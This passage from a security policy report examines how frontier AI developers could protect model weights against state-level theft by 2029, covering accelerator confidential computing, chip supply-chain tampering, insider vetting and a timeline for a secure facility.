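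4. Before accelerators exchange data, they check each other's identity without relying on the host. They encrypt everything they send each other, which is called interconnect encryption.
5. The accelerator encrypts its results before it gives the host access to that memory again.

The accelerator has to block the host before it decrypts the weights, because otherwise a compromised host could copy any weights decrypted before the block took effect.

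None of these steps stops someone from opening the chip while it holds decrypted data, so Thiergart and colleagues also require tamper protection around the computing circuits and memory. For example, sensors might detect a drill or probe and trigger erasure of the keys and weights. The draft lets each developer choose the exact mechanism based on its assessment of the threat.

Isolation, encryption and attestation all depend on the firmware that runs them. A state that stole the manufacturer's signing key could produce a malicious version of it that every chip would accept. Attestation can still reveal the change, but only if the developer checks for the exact version it has approved and not just for a valid signature.

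### What chip companies sell

NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on three generations of chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin). Thiergart and colleagues found two large gaps in Blackwell. Its memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed-off area of the host processor, so an attacker who breaks into the TEE can also get around the accelerator's protection. Commercial suppliers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop.

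Many Blackwell customers may have lacked even the host's half of this protection. NVIDIA sold Blackwell racks with its own Grace processor, but its comparison of Grace with the newer Vera processor lists confidential computing as supported only on Vera. To get the full protection with Blackwell, a developer apparently needed servers with another company's processor.

Rubin is a clear improvement. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected area covering a whole rack, including 72 Rubin accelerators, 36 Vera processors and the connections between them. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* adds that the rack encrypts every internal connection. If that is accurate, someone who tapped a wire between two chips would get only encrypted data.

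NVIDIA says its protected systems run at up to 98 percent of the speed of unprotected ones. At best, then, a developer with $10 billion of chips would lose the equivalent of $200 million of them, a small price for protecting a frontier model. NVIDIA also sells a version for AI developers who run their own software on dedicated machines in someone else's data centre. The developer checks the machines itself and doesn't have to trust the data centre's operator.

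But Rubin probably doesn't fully meet the SL5 draft. NVIDIA's Harris told reporters that the Vera processor's confidential computing feature makes the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment" possible, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. This suggests that the accelerators still rely on the host, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want them to control their own isolation. NVIDIA's description also doesn't cover attackers who open the equipment. Academic researchers have published physical attacks on commercial confidential computing, including some that intercept traffic between a server's processor and its memory.

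A physical attack on one chip can also undermine attestation elsewhere. A state could buy a chip of the right type, spend a year extracting its secret key in a laboratory, and then write software that uses the key to sign false records and pass for a genuine chip. A developer that sends its weights to any chip with a valid signature would send them to that software. This mainly endangers models on rented or customers' machines. Inside a Weight Enclave, the developer can list the chips it has installed and reject all others, which helps unless the state extracted a key from one of those chips before delivery.

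VentureBeat presents Rubin as a way for customers to verify their security cryptographically instead of trusting a cloud company's contract. This helps against a careless or curious cloud company, but much less against an OC5 operation, which can afford the laboratory.

It is less clear how well the alternatives to NVIDIA's chips protect weights. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's Trainium and AMD's MI300 among the hardware on which developers can already build confidential computing, but it doesn't describe what Trainium isolates or encrypts. Its examples don't include Google's TPUs, although it notes that Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for confidential computing for its highest-risk models. If a developer runs one model on several of these types of chip, its weights are only as secure as they are on the least protected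 type, because a thief can choose which to attack.

A company that buys suitable chips still has more work to do. Gekker and colleagues point out that confidential computing projects have focused on running finished models, while training involves equally sensitive material, including checkpoints. Each manufacturer has its own form of attestation, so a company that uses chips from several manufacturers has to build several systems for checking it. The isolation also makes suspected break-ins harder to investigate, because the security team can't simply look inside the protected memory.

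Chips can also leak information through side channels such as power use and radio emissions. IAPS thinks today's AI chips are probably poorly protected against this, and outsiders can't easily check because chip companies keep their designs secret. Shielded racks help, but not against a sensor hidden inside the rack.

### Which chips developers can still influence

Engineers have to settle a chip's security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Adding a circuit later means making a new version of the chip. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to approach suppliers during architecture planning and write the required features into purchase contracts. They warn that these features take years to develop but don't say how many.

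NVIDIA's release dates show only the end of this process. The company launched Rubin in January 2026 for delivery in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026). By June, NVIDIA described the chips as in full production. It must have finished the design well before the launch. In Signal Integrity Journal's *NVIDIA Kicks Off the Next Generation of AI with Rubin*, the company refers to its "annual cadence" of new generations, but it can work on several generations at once, so each chip may take longer than a year to design.

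The table shows the latest date a developer could still influence the architecture, under three assumed development times. The dates allow six months for installing and testing the chips.

| From architecture to volume delivery | For use by the end of 2028 | For use by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 |
| 3 years | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 |
| 4 years | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |

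As of December 2026, only one of these six dates is still in the future. If NVIDIA keeps releasing one generation a year, the next three will arrive in the second half of 2027, 2028 and 2029. It is almost certainly too late to make major changes to the 2027 generation, and probably too late for the 2028 generation. The 2029 generation is the first that a developer starting now could substantially influence, and a delay of even a few months would push its use into 2030.

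There are some reasons to be more hopeful. The SL5 Task Force, which has existed since March 2025, has included chip suppliers in its advisory group, so some of its requests may have reached designers in time for the 2028 generation. NVIDIA's product for AI developers also suggests that the company sees a market for protecting weights. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, so they don't have to persuade an outside supplier, though they face the same wait for the factory.

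New firmware might close some gaps on existing chips. For example, if Rubin already has the circuits to control its own memory isolation, NVIDIA might be able to remove the dependence on the host with an update. However, an update can't add a tamper sensor. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. In 2028, developers will probably have to make do with something close to Rubin.

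### Making better use of existing chips

Developers that make do with Rubin chips have to rely on the building's physical security for protections the chips lack. Guards, escorted technicians and shielded racks can make up for some of the missing tamper protection, because an attacker has to reach a chip before opening it. These measures protect less against a compromised host, because it is already inside the rack.

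A compromised host can misuse even approved programs. A model begins processing a prompt by looking up each token in a large table that is part of the weights. Looking up a row and copying a result to the output are both legitimate operations. If the host could order a lookup followed by a copy, it would receive a row of the table. By repeating this, it could collect the whole table using only approved operations. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and they found that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

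In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, and the owner doesn't have to trust the host processor. But a developer can't add such checks to a commercial chip without the manufacturer's help.

The other solution, which needs no help from the manufacturer, is to fuse many small kernels (programs that run on an accelerator) into one large one. If a single kernel takes in a prompt and returns only the next token, the host cannot redirect the steps in between. The developer then verifies that neither this kernel nor any combination of approved kernels can leak weights.

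Fused kernels would work best for a finished model that rarely changes. Each change to the architecture may require new kernels and new checks, and a model that spans several chips needs rules for what passes between them. Training is harder because it constantly changes the weights and saves copies of them. Interpretability research may be incompatible with fused kernels, since its purpose is to extract information about the model's internal workings. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether the approach is practical for any of these uses.

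Fusing also solves only one problem. On a Blackwell chip, the host's protected area would still help verify which kernels may run, and someone with physical access could still attack the memory. But a developer could start on fusing in 2027 with its own engineers and the chips it already has.

### A module that only runs models

Gekker and colleagues propose replacing general-purpose accelerators with a "secure weight module" for the most sensitive models. This tamper-resistant box would store the weights and do all the computing inside it. Banks keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules, which can sign a message without revealing the key.

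The module would do little besides accept prompts and return answers, and it would have no operating system or general-purpose commands. The weights would sit in a store that the developer can write to only once. Prompts, intermediate results and answers would use a separate area of memory, and fixed circuits between the two would keep the weights from moving into it. A second circuit would monitor the first and raise an alarm if it performed an operation that wasn't permitted.

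The main benefit of a simple device is that it gives attackers much less to attack. Confidential computing on a normal server depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A simple device is also easier to verify mathematically, which Gekker and colleagues consider impractical for ordinary processors with billions of transistors. Against an OC5 operation with a large stock of flaws unknown to defenders, removing software probably helps more than adding another layer of it.

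The module can only be so simple, however, because it still has to run a frontier model at a reasonable speed. Existing security modules do fairly simple cryptographic calculations, while this one would contain something close to a full AI accelerator. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 percent. The write-once store would also make frequent updates awkward.

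The module's answers would still reveal something about the model. A customer could use them to distill the model, or work out some of the weights by asking carefully chosen questions. The module could limit this by returning less detail, adding noise to its answers or looking for suspicious patterns of questions. Cryptographers spent decades proving which operations a security module can safely offer, but Gekker and colleagues note that no comparable research exists for AI models.

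They expect the complete module to be several years from production. They cite leading firms' estimates, from a 2023 book, that tamper resistance against states would alone take 18 months to four years. On those estimates, a project that began in January 2027 would finish that part between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. A working prototype by 2029 is plausible, but a fleet large enough to run a developer's main model is not.

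The experts behind the agenda ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the secure weight module eighth. Neither made the top ten when the ranking also accounted for the effort required and how much others are already doing. Leaving the module out of the top ten is reasonable if the aim is to meet a 2029 deadline, but less so if the module is an investment for the 2030s. Until then, RAND's data centre for finished models offers similar simplicity at the scale of a building, using components that already exist.

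### Tampered parts

All these designs assume that the developer receives the chip its supplier designed. Someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can add a hidden flaw that bypasses isolation, encryption and attestation together. An attacker can also tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power supplies before a data centre installs them. IAPS considers parts from China especially risky, but warns that products from elsewhere may also be unsafe. It wants Western governments to identify which data centre components come from China and move their production to more trusted countries, which would also reduce China's ability to cut off supplies.

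The Foundation for American Innovation lists hardware, firmware and the supply chain among the gaps in security standards for AI data centres. For now, Thiergart and colleagues mostly point to NIST's general guidance on supply chains. It starts with an inventory of suppliers, what each one provides, and how much damage a compromised product could do. The basic inventory covers only direct suppliers, so under the draft, developers would also look into their suppliers' suppliers and pass security requirements down the chain by contract.

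An inventory shows a developer where to look, but it doesn't detect tampering. The developer's contracts may not give it much influence over suppliers either. A small manufacturer may accept a customer's demands about its subcontractors, but the maker of a scarce AI chip may refuse them because it has many other buyers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, also manufactures most leading AI chips, whoever designs them, so a developer that finds TSMC's security inadequate has almost no alternative.

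Inspection can catch some altered parts. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to X-ray critical components, analyse their materials and test them electrically, before first use and periodically afterwards. They also want developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would expose a missing or broken feature, but not a hidden flaw that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal.

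Inspecting a random sample of chips is likely to catch widespread tampering but can easily miss a targeted attack. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 chips. If an attacker has altered 1 percent of them, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. If the attacker has altered only ten, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 percent chance, and the developer would have to inspect about 26,000 to reach 95 percent. Inspectors also need an untampered chip for comparison, and they won't have one if the attacker changed the design.

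Using several suppliers improves security only in some parts of the system. Two different encryptors in series make a link safer, but two types of accelerator that each hold the weights make theft more likely, because an attacker needs to break only one of them. If each type has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw, and the chances are independent, the risk that at least one does is 19 percent. A second accelerator supplier still protects the developer against shortages, which is one of the reasons Thiergart and colleagues give for diversity.

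The developer can also make a few critical parts itself or buy them from vetted manufacturers. The American government's Trusted Foundry programme provides such manufacturers, but private companies can normally use it only when working on government contracts. Thiergart and colleagues think it could supply some components if the government cooperates. It seems most useful for small security chips and encryptors, which a company needs in much smaller numbers than accelerators.

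No developer can inspect every device thoroughly, so it should start with those that cap outbound traffic at the edge of the enclave. A tampered accelerator still has to send the weights out, and a working cap makes that very slow unless the chip uses radio or another hidden channel, but tampering with a device that enforces the cap removes the limit for every machine behind it. A site may have only a few of these edge devices, so the developer can take apart several spares, X-ray every unit it installs and keep them under guard from the factory onwards.

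This order of priorities suits a developer that worries more about theft than about sabotage. To make tampering less likely, Thiergart and colleagues also want background checks on the suppliers' employees who design critical hardware. A developer can't run those checks without the supplier's consent, which the largest suppliers have little need to give.

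## Staff vetting and insider threats

A developer has more control over its own staff than over its suppliers' engineers, but it has to let some employees near the weights. An employee with a valid badge and a legitimate reason to be in the building can get past the guards and shielding without breaking anything.

### How states reach employees

Nevo and colleagues thought that even a crime syndicate could well succeed in bribing staff, but that only a state had much chance of getting an agent hired.

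A spy's first approach to an employee can look harmless. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario from OpenAI's staff training in which an employee keeps meeting the same friendly parent at a San Francisco playground. The parent asks about the employee's work and turns out to be a spy. OpenAI also warns staff about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés and attempts at seduction. Anthropic and Google give similar warnings.

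States can also use threats. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) mentions employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying. A background check is unlikely to predict this, because the employee may have a clean record and no wish to help the state, and the pressure may begin years after hiring.

### Cases in court

According to prosecutors, Linwei Ding began copying Google's secrets after working there for about three years. The Justice Department release reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal* alleges that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The secrets concerned Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, not model weights. In the same period he allegedly discussed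 becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, founded another, and prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme. Prosecutors say such programmes offer salaries, research funds or laboratory space to people who pass on foreign research. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government.

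If those dates are right, no check at hiring could have found Ding's ties to the two companies, because they began about three years later. If he had been required to disclose outside jobs, he would at least have had to lie to hide them.

In a more recent case, on 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* summarises the criminal complaint, which alleges that cameras recorded him several times near the room, which he had no permission to enter, and later showed him checking behind the television. Security staff found a similar device in his bag.

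NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* adds that Alfozan kept in touch with a Saudi royal who hoped to hire him for an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia. But the complaint doesn't establish that the Saudi government took part, and the allegations were unproven when prosecutors announced them. Alfozan's lawyer noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had found no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*.

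In an earlier case outside AI, two Twitter employees were alleged to have given Saudi representatives personal data about users, some of whom had criticised the royal family, in return for cash, a luxury watch and other benefits. The complaint, described in the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and Saudi National Charged*, also alleges that a go-between arranged meetings. The department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* records that one of the employees was convicted of acting as a foreign agent. An OC5 operation could offer much larger payments to someone with access to weights.

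None of these cases involved weights, so they are weak evidence of how often a recruited employee could get them. They are better evidence that trusted staff can misuse their positions, sometimes for a long time. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told Mint that for each person caught there are "half a dozen out there". He gave no data, though there are surely more cases than prosecutions.

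### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job in a company to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", a version of the form on which applicants for American security clearances disclose information such as foreign contacts, travel and debts. The company checks the answers only against sources it may lawfully use.

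| Level | Vetting | Obligations added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | As above, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Notice of travel, acceptance of the two-person rule |
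| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. If an employee's theft lasts 12 months and starts at a random point in the cycle, the chance that a screening falls within it is 92 percent with a 13-month interval and 67 percent with an 18-month interval. The screening might still find nothing, so the draft also calls for continuous monitoring, which becomes more intensive at each level. Warning signs trigger an early rescreening and can lead the company to suspend access.

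The two-person rule can protect the weights even if vetting fails. Suppose a state has recruited two of a company's 50 custodians. If one of them requests an operation and the system picks the second approver at random from the other 49, the chance of getting the accomplice is about 2 percent. If custodians can choose their own partners, the rule gives no protection against this pair. NIST's guidance, which the draft reprints, suggests rotating the duty for this reason.

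The restrictions on leaving may be the hardest to enforce. California courts generally won't uphold a contract that stops someone from joining a competitor, and AI researchers change employers often. A former custodian still has a duty to keep secrets, but the company can no longer monitor whether they do.

Another rule could require many more SenL-5 staff than a small group of custodians. At least two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Researchers who use the protected network also have to work in Red Zones, so the draft, read literally, requires a company to clear all of them to SenL-5 or have SenL-5 staff escort them all day. If one escort could watch ten people, 1,000 researchers would need 100 escorts.

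The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to be a working copy of a revised control, instead links vetting to unescorted access to the Weight Enclave. If the Red Zone rule changed in the same way, researchers could use a protected model from a secure office without all of them undergoing the strictest checks.

### What a private employer cannot do

A company can phone an applicant's former manager, but it can't search intelligence files to see whether the applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. This gap is serious because a trained agent will have prepared a past that survives ordinary checks. The company also can't compel anyone to answer its questions. Lying on the government's clearance form is a crime, but an applicant who lies on a company's form will usually lose only the job.

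State law also restricts how companies investigate people. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to report on someone's character or background. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the employer must disclose the inquiry's nature and scope, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a candidate its counterintelligence assessment.

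Lyons's concern is reasonable if the candidate is a spy, because the report would reveal what the company knows. But seeing the report may be an honest candidate's only chance to correct a mistake. A developer might avoid part of the problem by using its own investigators, since the requirements Just Security describes apply to reports from third parties.

Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know how much monitoring of existing staff is feasible in California, which gives employees rights over their personal data, or in Illinois, which requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans. An Illinois employer can make that consent a condition of the job, so the law is more a procedural burden than a ban. They also leave open in their draft how to screen people in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

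### Whether custodians need government clearances

Thiergart and colleagues call their framework the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but doubt whether it is enough for SL5. It probably isn't enough for the few people who could copy the weights, because the American government is much more likely than a developer to know who works for a foreign intelligence service. Clearances are no guarantee, however. Aldrich Ames held one as a CIA officer while he spied for Moscow.

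A developer can't simply apply for security clearances for its staff. According to RAND, an applicant needs a government agency as a sponsor and official duties that require classified information. Guarding a company's weights doesn't meet the second condition unless the work also involves classified information. Clearances are also normally limited to American citizens.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest three ways to involve the government:

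- A classified contract would give some staff a reason to hold clearances, but it might not cover everyone who handles the weights.
- An arrangement for sharing information would let officials warn a company about an applicant without granting a clearance.
- A new law could allow the government to vet people for sensitive AI jobs even if they never see classified information.

The second is the most promising for a 2028 deadline, because the government has already offered something close to it. In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, and listed personnel vetting as one possible form of help. Just Security proposes that officials keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would reduce the conflict with California's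 disclosure rules, but a rejected employee would have even less chance to challenge an error. Nevo's proposal for a national programme, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also includes personnel security.

The process is slow for companies that do qualify. According to recent figures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most of the government's background investigations, a first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, breaks this down into 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. A Secret clearance takes 197 days.

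Other published figures are lower, mainly because they leave out slow cases or parts of the process. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives an earlier average of 227 days for Top Secret, which excludes the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, but that figure also excludes the slowest tenth and covers only the investigation. All these figures warrant some caution because a review by GAO, the congressional audit office, found 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*.

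The slowest tenth of investigations matters for AI companies because researchers with relatives and former colleagues abroad are likely to be in it. If the 60-day and 97-day figures described the same kind of case, these investigations would take about 430 days on average. This is only a rough estimate because the figures cover somewhat different groups.

An application that started in January 2027 and took the average time would finish around the beginning of September. That is early enough for SL5 in 2028, but too slow for the Task Force's plan to switch to SL5 within six months of a decision. To meet that schedule, a company would have to begin clearing its custodians before it decided to switch. It could give them other work until they were cleared. The government similarly lets about 80 percent of the workers it vets start on a preliminary decision, but giving custodians access to the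 weights that early would defeat the purpose of the vetting.

### Vetting 1,000 people or 50

The following example uses invented numbers, apart from the 13-month interval. A developer has 1,000 people with enough access to help copy the weights. It can vet all of them to SenL-5, or first cut the number with that access to 50. Each case takes 40 hours of an investigator's time and includes five interviews, one with the employee and four with referees. The developer has ten investigators, who each work 1,800 hours a year.

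| | 1,000 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' time | 40,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Interviews | 5,000 | 250 |
| Time to finish the first round | 2.2 years | About 6 weeks |
| Rescreenings a year, at 13-month intervals | 923 | 46 |
| Chance of at least one recruited insider in two years | 86 percent | 10 percent |

The bottom row assumes that each person independently has a 0.2 percent chance of being recruited over two years. A state would probably concentrate on the remaining 50, which would raise each person's chance of being recruited. If that chance rose to 1 percent, the chance of at least one recruit would be 39 percent, less than half the figure for 1,000 people. Each person's chance would have to rise to about 4 percent, twenty times the original figure, to cancel the benefit.

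If the first company starts in January 2027, it finishes its first round in early 2029, and by then most of its early cases are due for rescreening. The same ten investigators have to do both the first round and the rescreening. The company could hire more investigators, but it would still have to trust 1,000 people. The second company finishes in February 2027 and can use the time it saves for deeper checks.

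Eligibility is a bigger obstacle to government clearances than the capacity to investigate applicants. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had more than 152,000 investigations pending in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, so another 1,000 would add less than 1 percent. A company that needs 1,000 cleared people may have to remove hundreds of foreign researchers from their jobs, while one that needs 50 may be able to fill those posts with US citizens.

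Cutting the number to 50 is as much an engineering project as a personnel decision. The other 950 have to work through the narrow interfaces described earlier, and the company has to find every forgotten permission, backup and administrator account that would let someone bypass those interfaces.

OpenAI has tried to limit some internal access. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes "information tenting", under which only staff admitted to a project may discuss it. The system slowed collaboration and frustrated some teams. Yet five people told NDTV about long-standing worries that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. Both accounts could be true if tenting covered only some projects or began after the worst problems. In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure,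 which suggests that much security work remained.

A company that also wants to protect its research ideas has to divide up the research itself, which costs much more in lost collaboration.

### Foreign researchers

Strict vetting could drive away the people who build the models. As of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. That figure overstates the share of foreign nationals, because it includes naturalised citizens and some Americans with foreign degrees. AI companies don't publish figures for their own staff. MacroPolo's talent tracker found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, and that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work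 at American institutions.

Anthropic briefly faced a form of nationality ban in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A longer ban could have pushed some of those employees towards foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, which already recruit abroad.

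Vetting can also treat people unfairly without a formal ban. C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) describes the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. Even careful screening can flag more innocent people than spies when spies are rare. Suppose two of 1,000 employees are spies, and screening catches half of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It would flag one spy and about 20 innocent people. If foreign relatives count as a warning sign, most of those 20 may come from the same few countries.

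Just Security proposes judging people by their contacts and conduct, and matching the depth of the check to the harm they could do. American arms-export rules already contain a model for this. They allow some transfers to foreign employees if the employer screens the employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties, and nationality alone doesn't exclude anyone. This is fairer than a ban, but it still disadvantages people who grew up in China, because they will usually have more contacts there. Export rules also have exceptions for nationals of partner countries that don't cover Chinese nationals, so employers may need individual licences to employ Chinese nationals in some jobs.

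Reducing access is a better answer because it leaves fewer people to judge. With the same error rate, a company that vets 50 people would wrongly flag about one person instead of 20, and could move that person to another job. Everyone else at the company would face lighter checks. The 50 posts might still go mostly to people with few foreign ties, but foreign researchers could continue to work on the company's best models.

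### Dissent and whistleblowing

Insider threat programmes look for unhappy employees. NIST notes that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede insider crimes, and recommends using personnel records to identify such patterns. An engineer who keeps telling managers that a model is unsafe could fit that description. If the engineer lost access as a result, colleagues might decide not to raise their own safety concerns.

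Security would get worse if staff kept quiet about problems, because a company can learn about its weaknesses from their complaints with less damage than from a theft. NDTV reported that OpenAI staff warned leaders and the board about weak security even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

Employees may also hesitate to give their employer a file on their debts, relatives and friendships. Cybernews' *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk* describes a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, who campaigned for SB 53, a California law with whistleblower protections for staff of large AI companies. Calvin says that OpenAI, during its lawsuit with Musk, tried to intimidate him by subpoenaing his private messages about the bill, including some with former OpenAI employees. Whether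 or not he is right, employees who have read about the dispute might well worry about how the company would use what they disclose.

A developer could reduce this risk by keeping vetting files away from managers and barring its insider threat team from treating a report to a regulator as a warning sign. Someone outside the employee's chain of command should review any decision to withdraw an employee's access soon after they raise a concern. These safeguards are easier to run for 50 custodians than for a whole company, and most potential whistleblowers would never need the most intrusive checks. But custodians are also the most likely to notice if the chief executive ordered an improper copy of the weights, so they need the strongest protection when they report one.

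## Whether the whole programme can finish by 2029

A company can vet 50 custodians in a few weeks, but it needs years to influence the design of a chip. To reach SL5 by a fixed date, it has to start the slow tasks first and fit the rest around them. Published estimates for the work range from about one year to five, mainly because they are based on different amounts of government help and different goals.

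### Published estimates

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues listed eight urgent measures, such as cutting the number of people who can access the weights and keeping all copies on a few monitored systems. They thought a company could carry out most of these within about a year if it made them a priority. But they warned the measures needed against the most capable states might take, say, five years.

Five years from that report is May 2029, and five years from now is December 2031. Nevo and colleagues also doubted that companies would start this work unless someone asked them to. Their estimate is optimistic in one respect, because their SL5 list leaves out anything that requires novel research.

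The SL5 Task Force's goals are readiness by 2028 or 2029 and a six-month switch to SL5, but it has not published a schedule for meeting them. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, estimates that the switch would take three to six months. The institute thinks that on the default path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Thiergart (2025) said in a conference talk, *Security*, that the work needed to happen within one to two years and that the effort was probably about three years late.

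Nevo's proposal for a national sprint, published by the think tank IFP, allows two to three years. If the sprint started now, it would end between December 2028 and December 2029. Nevo assumes that the White House coordinates the effort and that the government spends tens of billions of dollars on secure data centres. The plan calls for a feasibility study and small pilot sites before full-scale construction, but gives no dates for these steps. If the study took six months, the pilot 18 and the full site 30, the full site would be finished in mid-2031. Two to three years therefore seems more realistic for a working pilot than for a full-scale site.

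The fastest estimate comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. Dean expected a top-priority government effort to raise the protection of weights from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months. In the scenario, China steals an American model in early 2027, the American government finds out within a month, and AI systems become superhuman at cybersecurity. Security professionals polled at workshops mostly agreed that SL5 would require government help and take more than six months, which is consistent with Dean's estimate but also with a much longer one.

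Dean also sets an easier test than Greenblatt, who wanted an 80 to 90 percent chance of preventing theft over two years. Dean's version of SL5 gives the defender a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. If a state made a new, independent attempt every two months, the defender would have a 54 percent chance of preventing theft over two years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not estimate the total time, but says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities "would likely take years". Together, the estimates suggest that a company can make large improvements on its own within a year, but that getting close to SL5 takes longer unless a government treats it as an emergency.

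### A schedule from December 2026

A company that decides now has about 25 months until the end of 2028 and 37 until the end of 2029. Parallel tasks together take as long as the longest one, while the durations of sequential tasks add up. The table combines the durations given in earlier sections with an assumed range for the building's construction time, because neither Thiergart and colleagues nor Nevo gives one.

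| Task | Time | Earliest finish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 controls | 6–12 months | June to December 2027 | Cooperation from cloud suppliers |
| Hardware cap for one internal cluster | About 12 months | December 2027 | A list of all outgoing data |
| Top Secret clearances for custodians | 8 months on average | August 2027 | A government sponsor |
| Secure building on a site with power | 18–30 months (assumed) | June 2028 to June 2029 | Design and permits |
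| Chips that fully meet the SL5 draft | 30–54 months, including installation | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 | A willing chip company |
| Switch to SL5 | 6 months | 6 months after the building | Building, staff and controls all ready |

If the company accepts chips already on the market, the building sets the finish date. It has to be ready within 19 months for SL5 by the end of 2028, or within 31 months for the end of 2029. Waiting a year before deciding moves every date back by a year:

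| Time to complete the building | SL5 if the company decides in December 2026 | SL5 if it decides in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | December 2028 | December 2029 |
| 24 months | June 2029 | June 2030 |
| 30 months | December 2029 | December 2030 |
| 36 months | June 2030 | June 2031 |

A company that decides now can therefore take up to two and a half years to complete the building and still finish in 2029. If it waits until December 2027, it has about 18 months, which is realistic only for a small site with power already connected.

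Delays in getting electrical equipment may rule out the faster options for a completely new site. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, found that many data centre parts were on back order for several years, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the research, warned that companies could end up with dozens of sites that they cannot upgrade to the necessary level of security. The best candidate is probably a building whose generators and transformers have arrived but whose walls are unfinished.

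These dates are closer to the earliest possible finish than to the most likely one. If five parallel tasks each have an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, and delays are independent, the chance that all five do is 33 percent. The six-month estimate for the switch is also untested. If the switch took a year, a developer whose building took 18 months would reach SL5 in mid-2029 instead of December 2028.

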